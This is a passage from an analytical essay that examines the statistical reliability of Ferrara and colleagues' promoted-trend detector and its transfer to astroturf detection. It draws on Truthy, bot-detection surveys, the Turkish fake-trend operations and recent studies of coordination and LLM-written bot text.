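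Even with 75 independent cases, the usual formula for the standard error of an AUC would give a 95% margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points for a score of 75% and 3.5 points for a score of 95%. The gap between early and late detection is too large to be explained by sampling error, but small differences between methods or delays could be due to it.

These margins do not include the bias that would arise if the researchers selected features on the same hashtags they used for testing. By a rough calculation, if all 487 features were worthless and unrelated to one another, the best of them would still be likely to reach an AUC of about 60% on a collection of this size. Many of the real features overlap, which makes the effect smaller, but combining several features that scored well by chance makes it larger. This bias could therefore explain part of the 75% at the trending point, but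 could hardly explain the 95% afterwards.

The threshold raises a similar problem for the verdicts, though not for the AUC, which needs no threshold. For each experiment, the researchers picked the threshold that gave the highest F1 on the same scores they were judging. The precision and recall calculated above therefore reflect the best F1 the classifier could have achieved with hindsight. In live use, somebody would have to set the threshold using past trends, and the error rate on new ones would probably be higher.

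## Ferrara's concern with astroturfing and whether the method carries over

Menczer and Flammini had studied astroturf before they studied advertising. In 2010 they and four colleagues at Indiana University used a system called Truthy to look for political astroturf on Twitter ahead of the US midterm elections. Ratkiewicz, Conover and colleagues reported in *Detecting and Tracking Political Abuse in Social Media* (2011) that Truthy distinguished astroturf from ordinary political talk with over 96% accuracy.

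### Truthy

Truthy classified memes, which could be hashtags, usernames, web addresses or the full text of a tweet. It tracked about 305 million tweets between 14 September and 27 October 2010, and filters for political content and popularity cut these to 600,000. Reviewers, mostly the authors, then labelled 366 memes, 61 as "truthy" and 305 as legitimate. They called a meme truthy if many of the accounts spreading it seemed to do so in misleading ways, for example because they looked like robots or only retweeted one another.

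The classifier used 31 features of each meme. Nearly all of them describe the network of retweets and mentions, such as its size and how unevenly the links are spread among accounts. The others are six mood scores and the number of times visitors to the project's website had flagged the meme. The most informative feature was the average weight of a link, which is high when the same pairs of accounts retweet or mention each other repeatedly. For example, the bursts of activity on the hashtag #ampat came from one person who posted the same tweets from two accounts, over 41,000 tweets in total.

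The 96% figure is probably too high. It comes from a test in which Ratkiewicz and colleagues resampled the memes to make the two classes more equal in size. That test's results include 171 truthy memes, although only 61 existed, so most must be copies. If copies of one meme landed in both the training and the test data, the classifier was partly tested on memes it had been trained on. Without resampling, the classifier had an accuracy of 92.6%, compared with 83% for labeling every meme legitimate, and an AUC of 91%. It caught 45 of the 61 truthy memes and wrongly flagged 11 of the 305 legitimate ones.

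The labels are also not fully independent of the features. The reviewers looked for accounts that interacted only with each other, and the network features capture much the same thing. The scores therefore partly measure how well the program reproduces the reviewers' criteria. Ferrara and his colleagues later did not have this problem because they used Twitter's own labels for promoted trends.

Ratkiewicz and colleagues were surprised by their scores and suspected that many of the memes were failed campaigns, which leave small, odd-looking networks. They wrote that once a campaign attracts real users' attention, its spread becomes indistinguishable from an organic meme's. An astroturf detector would then have to work early, when the promoted-trend detector is weakest.

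### What Ferrara wanted to detect

Ferrara (2015), in *Manipulation and abuse on social media*, argued that abuse of these platforms was already doing damage outside them. He cites Cynk Technology, whose shares rose from less than 10 cents to more than $20 in a few weeks, giving the company a market value of over $6 billion. Bots and spam accounts seem to have created much of the discussion that drove up the price. He also cites an incident in April 2013, when hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. The Dow Jones index fell 147 points in three minutes, temporarily erasing $136 billion.

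A campaign detector might have helped with Cynk, because many accounts were trying to make a conversation look bigger than it was. It would have helped little with the false report, which came from a single trusted account. Thousands of people retweeted the report because they believed it, so its spread was mostly organic and would have looked that way.

Ferrara saw political astroturfing mainly as something done by social bots, which are accounts run by software that pass for people. In a survey article, *The Rise of Social Bots* (2016), Ferrara, Varol and colleagues argue that false information existed long before bots, but that bots can make any claim look popular and widely endorsed, and people have no defences against that yet. Varol's doctoral thesis, *Analyzing Social Big Data to Study Online Discourse and Its Manipulation* (2017), treats promotion campaigns and social bots as two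 forms of manipulation and estimates that between 9% and 15% of active Twitter accounts were bots.

The survey's features for recognising bots fall into the trend detector's five classes, plus one for the account's contacts. Using such features, the group's public tool *Bot or Not?* reached an AUC above 95% on 15,000 examples each of bots and people. The examples dated from 2011, and Ferrara and colleagues warn that newer bots may be harder to catch. They also call the need for labelled examples an intrinsic limitation of this kind of learning. They expected an arms race that would end only when early detection made deception expensive enough.

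It makes sense to use both a bot detector, which classifies accounts, and the trend detector, which classifies topics. A topic can be artificial even if most of the accounts tweeting about it belong to real people, since bots may only have started the conversation.

In his 2017 post for general readers, Ferrara promised to extend the trend detector to "coordinated information efforts such as fake news, conspiracy theories, anti-vaccination campaigns". Such material is not always coordinated, since sincere believers can spread a conspiracy theory without any organiser, and a centrally run campaign can also consist of true statements. A detector of promotion could at best find the organised part of what Ferrara lists, and the bot survey had said that algorithms could not establish whether a message was true.

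### The step from advertising to astroturf

In the 2017 article, Varol and colleagues claimed only that their framework could in principle be applied to astroturf campaigns, given training data that follow such campaigns over time. This doesn't imply that the detector they trained on advertisements would recognise an astroturf campaign without retraining.

The method may carry over to astroturfing because network and timing features measure how a message spreads, regardless of who pays for it. Anyone who runs many accounts has to coordinate them, which may leave traces that don't depend on the subject. Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu (2026), in *Beyond Content*, found such traces on Reddit. They studied 12,064 users, including 99 accounts that Reddit had linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency, which ran covert political accounts. These "troll" accounts posted again within a minute 25.2% of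 the time, compared with 12.8% for ordinary users.

The researchers trained one set of classifiers on what users did, such as starting a thread or replying to a comment, and another on what they wrote. The best behavioural classifier reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) of 94.9%, and the text classifier reached 91.2%. The gap was much wider when the classifiers were given only each account's first three actions, with 91.4% for behaviour and 74.2% for text. At least in this case, a covert campaign could be detected early from users' behaviour.

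However, all 99 trolls belonged to one operation, so the classifiers were tested on accounts much like the ones they had learned from. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, tested detectors on Twitter campaigns by different state actors. The detectors had mean F1 scores of 84% to 92% when trained and tested on the same actor, but only 52% to 55% when tested on a different one. Scores fell both for detectors that used the text of the posts and for those that used how the posts spread.

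This result is evidence against the idea that patterns of spread are the same whoever is behind them. The detectors in that study judged accounts, not hashtags, so the figures give little indication of how far the trend detector's AUC would fall. But one state's covert campaign presumably has more in common with another's than with a phone advertisement, and most of what the detectors learned from one state's campaign still did not carry over to another's.

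Astroturfing also works differently from advertising. An advertiser buys a place on the trending list, so the tweets that precede a promoted trend may have nothing to do with the placement. An astroturfer has to fake activity beforehand to get onto the list, and a detector trained on advertisements has had no chance to learn what that faked activity looks like.

The same difference could make astroturf easier to detect early than advertising, if someone retrains the detector, because the manipulation would already be in the data at the trending point. Early detection of astroturf might therefore exceed the 75% AUC reported for advertising, but that figure doesn't predict how well a retrained detector would do.

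Without retraining, the nearest-neighbour method also cannot flag a new trend that resembles nothing in its collection, because it always uses the five closest trends for each feature, however distant they are. A hashtag that fakes support for a politician may well be closest to organic hashtags about politics, and would then get a low score. Adding labelled astroturf to the collection would help, if researchers could find enough of it.

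### Fake trends in Turkey

Twitter's trends in Turkey are a large case of astroturfing, which the advertising data did not contain. In *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks*, Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues (2021) found that over 108,000 accounts had pushed more than 19,000 fake trends onto the trends list between June 2015 and September 2019. In the summer of 2019, fake trends made up on average 47% of the daily top five in Turkey and about a fifth of the top ten worldwide. The clients included betting sites, religious groups, professional groups appealing for jobs, and supporters of rival political parties.

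The operators deleted the posts that had created a trend, usually before the public saw it on the list. Anyone who collected the tweets afterwards would find mainly the reactions of people who had noticed the trend, so a detector that used only surviving tweets could easily classify it as organic. Elmas and colleagues found the fakes because a public archive had stored a 1% sample of tweets as they appeared, together with notices of later deletions. Ferrara and his colleagues also worked from an archive, which might have kept tweets that were later deleted if it stored them live. But none of their five classes of features measures deletion, so their detector would still have lacked the clearest sign of a fake trend.

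User features, which were the most useful for identifying promoted trends early, might be misleading here. In a sample of 1,031 still-active accounts, 486 looked human, with original tweets and real conversations. Elmas and colleagues suspect that most of these belonged to real people and that the operators had gained partial control of them. They contacted 13 owners and confirmed this in each case. Such accounts have the follower counts and posting histories of ordinary users.

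The Turkish case also shows a limit of the labels. Many clients had paid someone other than Twitter for their trends, so the 2017 article's definition would count these trends as organic. If any of the 852 trends labeled organic in the training data were fake, the classifier was trained to treat them as organic. The Turkish operation can't have affected the training data, since it began two years later and the data come from the United States list.

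Researchers and journalists have drawn wrong conclusions from these trends. In September 2018 the hashtag #SuriyelilerDefolsun ("Syrians get out") reached the Turkish trends list through fake activity and then attracted wide public attention. Several academic studies attributed the trend to the public, and one said it arose from fear of a new wave of migration. Elmas (2023), in *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends*, counts at least five studies that made this mistake. He later counted about 29,000 fake trends and 212,000 accounts for 2015 to 2022. Twitter removed accounts in bulk several times, but the operators soon replaced them, and the practice was still going on in 2023.

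A place on the trending list does not by itself generate much conversation. In *Effects of Algorithmic Trend Promotion*, Schlessinger, Garimella and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of trending on 418 of the Turkish hashtags and 75 that a network of party volunteers had promoted during India's 2019 election. These campaigns were not tied to outside events that could explain a rise in tweets. The researchers removed the planted tweets and looked at users who tweeted a hashtag that nobody they followed had used before. New tweets rose by 60% to 130% within five minutes of trending, but this was only about one extra tweet a minute. Most of the later growth came through ordinary contact between users. The list mainly helped campaigns by taking their hashtags to people outside their own networks.

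If a paid place on the trends list works in a similar way, most tweets under a promoted hashtag don't result directly from it either. They may come from the advertiser's own accounts and their followers, or from people who saw the hashtag on television. The detector's high scores after trending could then depend on the rest of the marketing campaign, which an astroturfer doesn't need to imitate. But a promoted trend stayed at the top of the list for 24 hours, so its effect may have been larger than the one Schlessinger and colleagues measured.

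### Coordination and machine-written text

*TeleTwin* (2026), a study of covert campaigns on the messaging service Telegram, reports that researchers have turned from judging single accounts to looking for coordination between them, because skilled operators mix software with human-run accounts. Ferrara's later work also looks at coordination. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025) cites several of his papers on the subject, including *Unmasking the web of deceit*, with Luceri, Pantè and Burghardt, on coordinated activity behind information operations on Twitter, and a paper with Cinus, Minici and Luceri on activity across platforms before the 2024 US election. He has also worked on using language models to detect influence campaigns.

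The bot survey had already described systems that detect accounts acting in synchrony. They avoid some of the trend detector's problems because they don't need advertisements as examples or a hashtag that has already trended. They could help with cases like the Indian campaigns, in which real volunteers posted prepared messages from their own accounts at an agreed time. A bot detector would have had no automated accounts to find. But fans and activists also act together openly, so synchrony alone does not show that anyone is hiding an organiser.

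Copied text is one of the easiest signs of coordination to find, but campaigns that use language models don't need it. *TeleTwin* describes many accounts pushing the same content into a trend as a surface signal that these models make easy to avoid. Ferrara had warned in 2023, in *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT*, that bots could now produce human-like text and that detectors would need new ways to analyse content.

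Flammini and Menczer have since helped to measure how well detectors cope with such text. In Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, they and their co-authors started with 73,521 real messages that 6,326 people had posted on Reddit and Telegram in 17 languages. For each message, they had language models write a reply at the same point in the conversation, imitating the person's views and style. They then trained classifiers to tell the real messages from the imitations and tested them on a second collection, with posts from real Twitter bots that had accidentally revealed that they used a language model.

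A classifier that used hand-made linguistic features had an AUC of 86% on the researchers' own data but only 60% on the real bots. The AUC of their best new model, which learned directly from the text, fell from about 96% to 72%. The trend detector's content features, such as the frequency of nouns and adjectives, are also hand-made.

These results don't directly show how well a program would classify hashtags. Trokhymovych and colleagues classified single posts, while the trend detector summarises hundreds, and a weak cue can become useful when averaged over many posts. Their classifiers also look for machine authorship, not promotion, and advertisers and ordinary users alike can have a model write their posts. But the trend detector learned its content cues from tweets of early 2013, when no campaign could have a language model imitate ordinary users on this scale. An astroturfer can now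 reword every post with little effort. Rewording doesn't hide when the accounts post or whom they retweet, so network and timing features should be less affected.
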